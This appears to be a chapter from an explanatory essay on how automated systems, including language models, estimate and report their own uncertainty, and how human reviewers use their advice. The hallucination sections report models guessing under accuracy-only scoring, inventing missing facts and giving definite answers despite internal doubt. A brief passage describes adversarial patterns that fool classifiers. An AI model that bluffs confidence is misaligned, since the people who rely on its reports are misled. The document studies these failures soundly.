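Suppose the image-recognition system at the bridge has classified 1,000 past convoys as military or civilian, and somebody later found out what each one was. The following table groups these invented results by the confidence the system reported.

| Stated confidence | Convoys | Classified correctly | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
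| 95% | 500 | 425 | 85% |

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. This system is overconfident at every level, by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which can change the officer's decision. If there is an 80% chance that the target is a military convoy, striking is the better choice as long as hitting civilians is less than four times as bad as letting a convoy escape. If the chance is 70%, striking is better only if hitting civilians is less than 2.3 times as bad.

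The simplest correction is to use the table itself and read every 95% as 85%. With more confidence levels than three, engineers often use temperature scaling, which shrinks all the estimates by one constant T:

corrected log-odds = log(p / (1 − p)) / T.

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 2.94. Dividing that by a T of 1.7 gives 1.73, which converts back to a confidence of 85%. The same T turns 80% into 69% and 60% into 56%, close to the hit rates in the table. Engineers choose T using cases that the system did not train on, because the system is usually more accurate on its training cases. The correction never changes which answer is more likely, so the system makes as many mistakes as before, but its confidence better matches how often it is right.

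A well-calibrated program can still give poor estimates for individual convoys. If seven in ten convoys are military, a program that ignored the image and reported "military, 70%" every time would be perfectly calibrated. Calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a third of the convoys scoring 80% travel on rainy nights, and that six in ten of these are military, compared with nine in ten on clear nights. The 80% is correct on average, but too high when it rains and too low when it is clear. An engineer can find these errors only by sorting the results by weather, which requires a record of the weather on each night.

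*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a paper on military decision support, suggests that a system report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, rather than predict a 90% chance of an uprising. This wording reminds the reader that the figure describes past cases, which the new case may not resemble.

### Noise and ignorance

A model may give a probability near 50% because the image is so blurred that military and civilian trucks look the same, or because the image is sharp but shows a type of truck that was rare in the training data. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, which means it comes from noise in the data, and the second epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge. Probasco and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin. Tossing it thousands of times would make an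 observer very sure that the chance of heads is 50%, but no better at predicting the next toss.

A single probability doesn't show whether a model is uncertain because the data are noisy or because it has seen too few similar examples. Comparing several models can separate the two. Engineers train, say, five models on different random samples of the same data and give all five a new image of a truck. If the data contain many similar trucks, the models will have learned much the same thing. If there are few, what each model learned depends on which examples happened to be in its sample, so their answers vary more.

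For the blurred image, all five might put the chance of a military convoy at 50%. For the unfamiliar truck, they might put it at 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. The average is 50% in both cases. If p is one model's probability and m is the average over the models, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The total uncertainty is 0.25 for both images. For the blurred image, all of it is in the first term, which measures noise. For the unfamiliar truck, 0.133 is noise and 0.117 is disagreement among the models, so nearly half of the uncertainty comes from what the models have not learned.

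The two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. More training pictures of the rare truck would bring the five models' predictions closer together, but would not resolve the uncertainty about the blurred image. The officer can still resolve that by sending the drone to collect information the image lacks.

Comparing the predictions of several models can reveal only errors that the models don't share. If all the training pictures come from one country, where every truck with a canvas cover is military, five models may all give a 95% probability that a foreign farmer's canvas-covered truck is military. Their agreement is not evidence that they are right, just as agreement between two sensors that share a faulty component is not evidence that their readings are correct.

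### Passing a case on

A system can use an estimate of its error to decide when to abstain and pass a case on. Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, sets the threshold. Let an error carry a loss of 1, a correct answer a loss of 0, and abstaining a loss of c. If the likeliest answer has a probability p of being right, the expected loss from answering is 1 − p. The system should therefore abstain when 1 − p is greater than c, or equivalently when p is less than 1 − c. If abstaining is a tenth as bad as an error, the system should abstain below 90% confidence.

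On the 1,000 convoys, a system that answers every case makes 249 errors, for a penalty of 249. Under the rule, the overconfident system answers only the 500 cases that it scores at 95%. It makes 75 errors and passes on the other 500 cases, for a total penalty of 125. After correction, none of its estimates exceeds 85%, so it passes on all 1,000 cases, for a penalty of 100. Abstaining reduces the penalty even when the confidence estimates are poor, and good calibration reduces it by a further fifth.

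On these figures, if having a person settle a convoy really incurs only a tenth of the loss from an error, the classifier should refer every convoy to a person. That tenth is doubtful, because it has to cover the person's time, the delay and the person's own mistakes. An analyst who is wrong about one convoy in five already incurs twice that loss through mistakes alone.

An analyst's accuracy also varies from case to case, so some systems learn when to defer to her. Engineers train a second model on her past decisions in cases with known answers, to predict how likely she is to be right about a new case. The system passes a case to her when her chance of error, plus a penalty for using her time, is lower than its own chance of error. In this invented comparison, the penalty is 0.02 per case.

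| Case | Machine's chance of error | Analyst's chance of error | Chow's rule with c = 0.1 | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image at night | 30% | 40% | Pass on | Keep |
| Clear image of an unusual truck | 8% | 1% | Answer | Pass on |

Chow's rule gets both cases wrong because it depends only on the machine's confidence. In the off-switch game, waiting for a person is worthwhile only if she errs rarely enough, and learned deferral repeats that calculation for every case. It needs good records of the analyst's work, including on cases that the machine would normally keep. It also assumes that she will work as she did when engineers collected the records, which is doubtful if she now receives only the difficult cases, or forty of them at once.

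### A guarantee from 99 cases

Conformal prediction guarantees an error rate, whereas calibration and model disagreement only provide estimates. The method produces a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90% of the time for a target of 10% errors. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, and interest has grown rapidly in the last ten years or so.

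1. Train a model, and keep back 99 cases with known answers that it has not seen.
2. Give each of the 99 an error score, for example 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new case, include every possible answer whose score is no worse than 0.85, which here means every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

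If the model gives a new convoy a 70% chance of being military, 20% of carrying aid and 10% of being commercial, the set is "military or aid". If the figures are 92%, 5% and 3%, the set is "military" alone. In general, with n cases kept back and a target error rate of α, the method takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and guarantees that

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α.

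The proof pools the new case with the 99 old ones. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank. It is therefore among the lowest 90 at least 90 times in 100, and whenever it is, the true answer is in the set. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) stresses how little this assumes, since the model can be of any kind and the data can have any distribution. A bad model still meets the target, but its sets include so many answers that they are of little use.

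The guarantee holds on average over cases, not for each case. Suppose eight convoys in ten travel on clear nights and the rest on rainy ones, and the sets contain the truth 95% of the time on clear nights but 70% on rainy nights. The average is 90%, but an officer who works on a rainy night faces three times the stated error rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reports proofs that a guarantee for each case is impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions, and *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds that the only exception is to include every answer, which is useless. Engineers can, however, get a guarantee for rainy nights as a group by keeping back 99 rainy cases and calibrating on those alone.

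The officer could also misread the 90%. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and 40 sets in every 100 contain both. Those 40 can't be wrong. If ten sets in 100 leave out the correct answer, all ten are among the 60 that contain a single answer, so single-answer sets are wrong 17% of the time. She is also most likely to act on these sets. The 90% also depends on which 99 cases the engineers kept back. For any one batch, the long-run figure will typically be about three points higher or lower.

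Guaranteeing a lower error rate takes more data. The method needs at least 999 held-out cases to guarantee an error rate of one in 1,000 without listing every possible answer. Serious decisions require low error rates, but they usually have the fewest past cases.

### When new cases differ from old ones

All these methods use cases that somebody has already checked to estimate how often a system is wrong. A distribution shift, in which new cases differ from the checked ones, can therefore make both the answer and the error estimate unreliable. Probasco and colleagues illustrate distribution shift with aerial photographs from research on finding flooded buildings. A model trained on photographs of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is very different. They also note that models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began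 to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

Suppose the army moves the convoy system to a new country, where the true answer scores worse than 0.85 in 30% of cases. The sets now contain the truth only 70% of the time, but they may be as small as before, so the screen looks the same. If somebody checks the next 50 convoys, they will notice the problem, because about 15 sets will miss the truth and the guarantee allows only five misses. But in war nobody inspects most of the trucks that get away, and it may be impossible to inspect the ones the army has destroyed.

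Without the true answers, a system can still compare new inputs with old ones. Software can detect that German roofs look different from Houston roofs and pass those images to a person. But this comparison can't detect when inputs that look the same come to mean something different. In the invented border crisis, a program that monitored only the troops would have detected nothing unusual when the bluffers joined in.

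Rare events cause a different problem. Probasco and colleagues point out that there are at most hundreds of past uprisings to learn from, while weather forecasters have vastly more examples. A guarantee that holds on average may not cover the rare cases at all. In the invented warning system, an attack was under way at one check in 10,000. A conformal system that never included "attack" in its sets would be right 99.99% of the time, far more often than a 10% error target requires, and would miss every attack. Engineers could ask for a separate 90% guarantee for attacks, but they would need records of at least nine attacks, and there are no records of a nuclear missile attack on the United States or Russia.

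Deliberate manipulation breaks the guarantee more directly. An enemy who searches for a paint pattern that defeats a classifier chooses the new case based on the system's errors, so that case is no longer exchangeable with the old ones. The enemy can also search for patterns that produce a wrong answer with high confidence, so the system does not abstain. The same pattern may defeat five models trained on the same pictures.

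| Failure | What the system can observe | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred image of a familiar truck | Probabilities near 50% | It reports doubt |
| Truck with few training examples | Disagreement among several models | It often reports doubt |
| Landscape unlike the training images | Inputs far from the old ones | It reports doubt if engineers built in the comparison |
| Familiar images with a new meaning | Nothing until true answers arrive | It stays confident |
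| Mistake that runs through all the training data | Agreement among several models | It stays confident |
| Pattern chosen by an enemy | Often nothing unusual | It may stay confident |
| Wrong goal | Nothing | It stays confident |

People can also make the kinds of errors shown at the bottom of the table. The doctors in the outbreak example were just as confident of a wrong answer, and anyone who relied on the same pictures of canvas-covered trucks could make the same mistake as the five models. But a person may have other sources that nobody gave the machine, such as a driver's clothes or a rumour in the village.

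### What a language model's confidence measures

A large language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then drawing one. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D and compare them with how often those answers are correct, as with any classifier. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints such a comparison for OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, in which it learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which it received rewards for preferred answers.

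With free text, the probabilities are harder to interpret. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer in different words, so the probability is split between them. Researchers can instead ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree in meaning, which is the disagreement method with one model in place of five. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), then 15 June, then 1 January. All three answers were wrong, and their disagreement alone would have shown that the model was guessing.

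A model's answers can vary even on easy questions. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. But consistent answers can still be wrong. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) tests doubt signals that need no human-labelled examples and finds that they compete well with a labelled dataset in deciding when to abstain. Their main limitation is that they miss errors the model repeats with confidence, because there is no doubt to detect.

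A user can also ask the model how sure it is. The model generates its reply as text, which doesn't guarantee that "90% sure" matches either its probabilities or how often it is right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which confidence stated in words performed poorly or did not carry over to new tasks. It also cites work in which further training improved stated confidence, and an experiment in which larger models were better calibrated when given the right prompt. Engineers can therefore train and test stated confidence, but users can't assume it is accurate.

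### Why models learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible false statements and trace them to both stages of training. Pretraining fits a model to text, but some of the facts in text follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.

To show what follows, they compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take a mixture that is half true statements and half random false ones, and classify each as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Let C be the share that this method misclassifies, and E the share of false statements in what the model writes. Then

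E ≥ 2C − r − δ,

where r is the ratio of valid to false statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays r is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, C is close to a half and nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong.

The share of such facts can be estimated from the training text. Alan Turing found that the fraction of a sample that appears exactly once indicates how much of the population the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made an earlier version of this argument. A model that doesn't know a birthday can represent its ignorance perfectly by giving all 365 dates the same probability, but when it writes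 a sentence it has to pick one date, and a reader can't tell from the sentence that the other 364 were just as likely.

A language model could write "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates, because it answers from a database and a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain. This does not explain why models still guess after the later training that is supposed to correct them.

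Kalai and colleagues attribute models' tendency to guess to the way developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", even a random birthday with one chance in 365 of being right. For example, two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first declines the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four of them right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite making 36 errors. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

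Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a target of 90% the penalty is nine points. The model that declines still scores 60, while the guesser falls to 64 − 324, or −260. This is Chow's rule again. Compared with a right answer, declining costs one point and an error costs ten, so passing costs a tenth of an error and the threshold is 90%.

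IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* reports an example of the effect in real models. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini appeared more accurate than a small GPT-5 model but was wrong 75% of the time. The GPT-5 model declined more questions and made fewer errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, is the peer-reviewed version of the argument. Scoring models only on accuracy indisputably rewards guessing, but it is less certain how much of the guessing comes from the scoring, since a model might also guess because its training text contains few people admitting ignorance.

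### Questions without an answer

A model that abstains on obscure birthdays might still answer a question that nobody could answer without more information. In one example from Kirichenko and colleagues, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The owner hasn't mentioned the dog's weight, so a good reply would ask for it.

Researchers tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had false premises or no known answer. Others lacked a necessary fact, often because the researchers had deleted everything before the final question in an ordinary mathematics or science problem. They mainly measured how often a model abstained when it should have, and they counted any reply that expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem as an abstention.

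Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical cases. Model size made almost no difference, even between versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Further training for reasoning, or writing out intermediate steps before answering, made two models better at solving problems but reduced their abstention by 24% on average. When a question lacked a necessary fact, they often invented it and continued.

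Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one model through successive stages of training, and the results support the scoring explanation. The model mostly got better at abstaining as it learned from examples and human preferences, except on questions with missing context. It then got worse when it received rewards for answers that a program could check as right or wrong, a scheme that resembles an exam with no credit for "I don't know".

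The reasoning models also expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that such models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

Kirichenko and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right in 88% of the cases that people checked. That is accurate enough to compare averages, but small differences are unreliable. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) listed the situations in which to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying inability to reason about uncertainty, but it does show that part of the failure came from how the models interpreted the task. These models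 date from 2024 and early 2025, and several generations have followed.

*When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports a test with clinical cases that resembles the outbreak in which the true infection was missing from the doctors' list. The researchers removed the correct answer from a multiple-choice question and left an option for "insufficient information". GPT-4o chose that option most often, in 38% of cases, followed by its smaller version at 37%. The newer GPT-5 had the highest hallucination rate, 81%. These are poor results, but the wording of the option may have contributed to them. If a description contains enough to diagnose the patient, the information is sufficient even though the correct answer is not on the list. A model that chose the closest remaining option may have misinterpreted the task rather than failed to detect that the answer was missing. An option reading "none of these"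 would have been a better test. The models were also not recent, as even GPT-5 was about a year old when the results appeared.

### How current models compare

More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge launched in October 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that specialises in comparing models. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no penalty for declining to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right. The highest net scores were 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

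A year earlier, the best models scored only slightly above zero on the first version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it, and the improvement is larger than the difference between the two scores. Models can raise their scores by knowing more or by making fewer wrong guesses.

For some models, the percentages of right and wrong answers can be calculated separately. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have got about 22% of questions wrong. This means it gave a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, this proportion, called the hallucination rate, was 11%. Its net score was 54, which implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon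 answered fewer questions correctly than Fable but scored higher because it declined most of the questions it would have got wrong.

The gap would be much wider if errors were penalised more heavily. With Kalai and colleagues' nine-point penalty, Carbon's score would still be positive, while Fable's would be about −130. That comparison isn't quite fair to Fable, which might decline to answer more often if told about the heavier penalty. But users seldom mention a penalty when they ask ordinary questions, so they get whatever balance between answering and declining the developer has chosen.

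A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, since a program that always declined to answer would have a rate of zero. The lowest rate in the October test was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, which did not have one of the three highest net scores and so must have got fewer than half the questions right. In an earlier edition of the results, Artificial Analysis listed a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters.

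Models can also express uncertainty more easily about facts recalled from memory than about long answers that rest on research. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a set of 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38% of cases with search.

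Searching is a way for a model to check its answers, and it removed some errors more fully than others. On the research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's references that were faulty from 39% to 7%, and the share of claims that the cited source did not support from 84% to 30%. With search, the model was much better at finding real documents than at reporting only what was in them. Unsupported claims are harder for a reader to notice than faulty references, because the cited source is real.

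### Can machines doubt their own picture?

The part of the fourth premise about doubt is false in its original form. A calibrated classifier that follows Chow's rule answers when the image is clear and passes the case on when rain has spoiled it. The officer must do the same to pass the test for awareness of error, and the convoy is just as safe when a classifier does it by arithmetic.

The more defensible version is that machines fail in unfamiliar cases, where nobody has listed the possible errors. Theory gives this some support, because every method described here estimates error from past cases and can leave a system confident when familiar signs acquire a new meaning. The abstention tests also support it. They come close to the test for awareness of error, since they remove a necessary fact and check whether the answer changes. Most models from 2024 and 2025 still answered. The AA-Omniscience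 results show large gains since then, but they concern facts that a model has not learned. A model that declines an obscure question about law may still invent a dog's weight when the question omits it.

Carbon and Fable are both among the most capable language models of 2026, but on questions they can't answer correctly, one gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining about a tenth of the time and the other about two thirds. The difference is probably due to training and instructions, which suggests that failure to abstain is more likely a problem developers have only partly corrected than a fixed limit of machines. Nobody has a comparable remedy for shared false beliefs or deliberate deception.

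Stakes are a separate difficulty, because Chow's rule requires someone to specify how harmful an error would be. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty for an error depends on the problem, the application and the users, which makes it impractical to set in a general test. They propose that testers state a somewhat arbitrary penalty instead. A model that declines below 90% confidence both for a quiz question and for the dog's dose accounts for its chance of error, but not for the fact that only a wrong dose could kill the dog. Researchers could test for this by asking pairs of equally difficult questions that differ only in their stakes, and counting how often a model declines each.

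## People deciding with automated advice

If a language model invents a dog's weight when calculating a dose, a vet who checks the answer before the dog is given the medicine may prevent harm. Most plans for using automated advice in high-stakes decisions include a human reviewer, in the hope that the reviewer will notice errors the system misses. Whether the review helps depends on how many of the system's mistakes the reviewer catches and how many of its correct answers the reviewer overturns.

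Say that a system answers a yes-or-no question in 1,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer catches 80% of the errors, which removes 40 of the 50. But he also reviews the 950 correct answers, and each one he overturns becomes a new error. If he overturns more than 40 of them, about 4.2%, the total goes up. In general, if the system errs at a rate e, and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors and overturns a share f of its correct answers, he reduces the total only when

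f < c × e / (1 − e).

| Reviewer | Errors removed | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Catches 80% of errors, overturns 2% of correct answers | 40 | 19 | 29 |
| Catches 80% of errors, overturns 20% of correct answers | 40 | 190 | 200 |
| Catches 16% of errors, overturns 2% of correct answers | 8 | 19 | 61 |

The reviewer with 200 errors is right 80% of the time on his own and always substitutes his own answer for the system's. As systems improve, reviewers can also overturn a smaller share of correct answers before they do more harm than good. If the system errs in only 1% of cases, a reviewer who corrects 80% of its errors can overturn at most 0.8% of its correct answers before he reaches that point.

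All errors have equal weight in these counts. If the reviewer's job is to stop strikes on civilians, and stopping a legitimate strike is a tenth as bad as letting a strike on civilians through, the reviewer can stop up to 42% of legitimate strikes and still reduce the harm.

In the last row of the table, the reviewer relies on the same data as the system. Forty of the 50 errors come from misleading images, which mislead him too, and he can catch only 80% of the other ten. He is as careful as the reviewer in the second row, but he makes the results worse. His employer may not notice, because his approval looks the same as an independent reviewer's. About 4% of the answers he approves are wrong, compared with about 1% for an independent reviewer.

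### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well people did with the system's help. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either people alone or the AI system alone, whichever was better.

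An organisation that has to keep a person in charge should therefore usually give that person the system's advice. But an organisation that can choose who or what decides, and cares only about the measured outcome, would on average have done better by using the person alone or the system alone, whichever performed better.

The average combines two very different results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks.

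| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If people and AI made independent errors, both would be wrong about the same bird only 5% of the time, so someone who always knew which to believe could reach 95% accuracy. The participants came close to that. The same calculation gives 88% for the hotel reviews, but the participants did worse than if they had accepted the AI's answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the machine. The participants judging hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time on their own, barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding which answer was right when they disagreed with the AI.

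This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the results. It implies that people are best at catching the machine's errors on tasks where they need the machine least, which weakens the case for human review.

The averages also combine very different studies, and chance explains almost none of the variation between their results. An average across hotel reviews, medical images and legal predictions is therefore a poor estimate for any one of them. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In those three, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

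These experiments mostly predate today's generative models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) applies the same method to generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. On decision tasks, AI alone now outperforms people alone by a clear margin, so the conditions in which a reviewer adds accuracy are becoming rarer.

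The second of those figures needs some caution because few researchers had tested the AI by itself, so it rests on 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. They accepted only peer-reviewed experiments, so the newest models are probably scarce in the data.

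### Judges who overrule the score

The New York judges in Kleinberg's study decided bail without seeing the model's ranking. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who see a tool's risk scores and may overrule its recommendation. The tool rates each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends jail for those with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and more than half of the recommendations to jail.

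A judge may overrule the tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

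As in New York, nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this from differences between judges who received similar cases. For example, if 14% of low-scoring defendants offend under judges who release 80% of them, and 16% under judges who release 90%, extending the trend gives an estimate of 18% for a judge who releases them all. The conclusion depends heavily on this step, because without it the records are compatible with any share of worse-performing judges from 0% to 98%. Other ways of extending the trend gave similar results, which is reassuring, but they are all extrapolations.

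The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and used the information it had in much the same way, but they seem to have differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. After a hearing about someone who had committed a serious violent crime while on release, the worse judges also jailed more of the low-risk defendants who came next, although those defendants had nothing to do with the crime.

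These better judges are the best evidence so far for the fifth premise, that people take their possible error into account. They noticed things that the formula left out and overruled it for good reasons. But they were a small minority, and an employer would have found it hard to identify them beforehand. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. Some of their success may also have come from helping defendants rather than judging them, since they more often ordered treatment or counselling as a condition of release.

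The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. Much of the information the better judges used was therefore already in writing, and a later version of the tool might use it too.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, without checking as much as the case requires. The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a military task. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide from pictures whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. Participants then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some read that the adviser had been tested extensively,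 and others that testing was still under way.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much and that more knowledge corrects this.

That may be right, but a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants had identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, about as many as they would have got by guessing. Someone guessing has good reason to accept advice from a tested system. In this experiment the advice was wrong about half the time, however well tested the system was said to be, so following it couldn't help much. The participants had no way of knowing that. The far end of the curve also probably represents few people, since only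 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What Is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were also under 26 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates are about 8% and 18%.

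The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the matched public changed theirs equally often either way. The cadets therefore came close to passing the test for awareness of error.

It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues credit military education and experience with AI, but the cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the public. The cadets' advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but other differences could explain it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when ChatGPT had made AI familiar, and they had volunteered from a single course.

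The results for distrust are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that training had reduced over-reliance without reducing aversion. But the comparison seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. It covers 1,592 trials, and 702 people with five easier rounds each and AI advice in four out of nine would produce about 1,560 in total. Someone who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice, and the 44% would be a poor measure of distrust.

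Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as an example of aversion, arguing that the crew rejected what Aegis correctly showed. But the adviser who passed on the false report that the aircraft was descending had not checked his console, which is different from distrusting it.

Neither aircraft experiment could measure what people do when a system gives no warning. This gap is serious because a reviewer who sees only the cases a system flags can correct its false alarms but not its misses.

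### What makes a reviewer better

People rely more on advice when a task is harder. In the nine-country experiment, they changed their answers three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft. This could be sensible, since a person who sees less should give more weight to another source. But it becomes dangerous when the difficulty also affects the system, as when rain hides a truck from both the officer and the camera.

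A good system also makes review harder by giving reviewers almost no practice at recognising errors. Someone who checks 100 cases a day from a system that is right 99.9% of the time will meet an error about once every ten working days, and between errors he comes to see checking as a waste of time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review finding that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong may therefore understate how much people will rely on a system that is almost always right. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust software they seldom had reason to question.

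People can also fail to correct for changes in an automated system. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool that advised American officials on whether to detain immigrants. After June 2017 the tool no longer recommended releasing anyone, but officers overruled its recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before. Their supervisors also became more likely to reverse the releases that officers did order, so human review did little to offset the change. They may have been following a new policy rather than trusting the tool.

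A reviewer who knows the system's error rate can work out how much evidence he needs to overrule it. If the system is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of its answer. He should reverse it only if he has separate evidence that favours the opposite answer by more than 19 to 1, assuming both mistakes are equally bad. If the system is right only 70% of the time on rainy nights, he needs evidence of more than about 2.3 to 1. If he used a single overall error rate, he would overrule the system too rarely on rainy nights and too often in clear weather.

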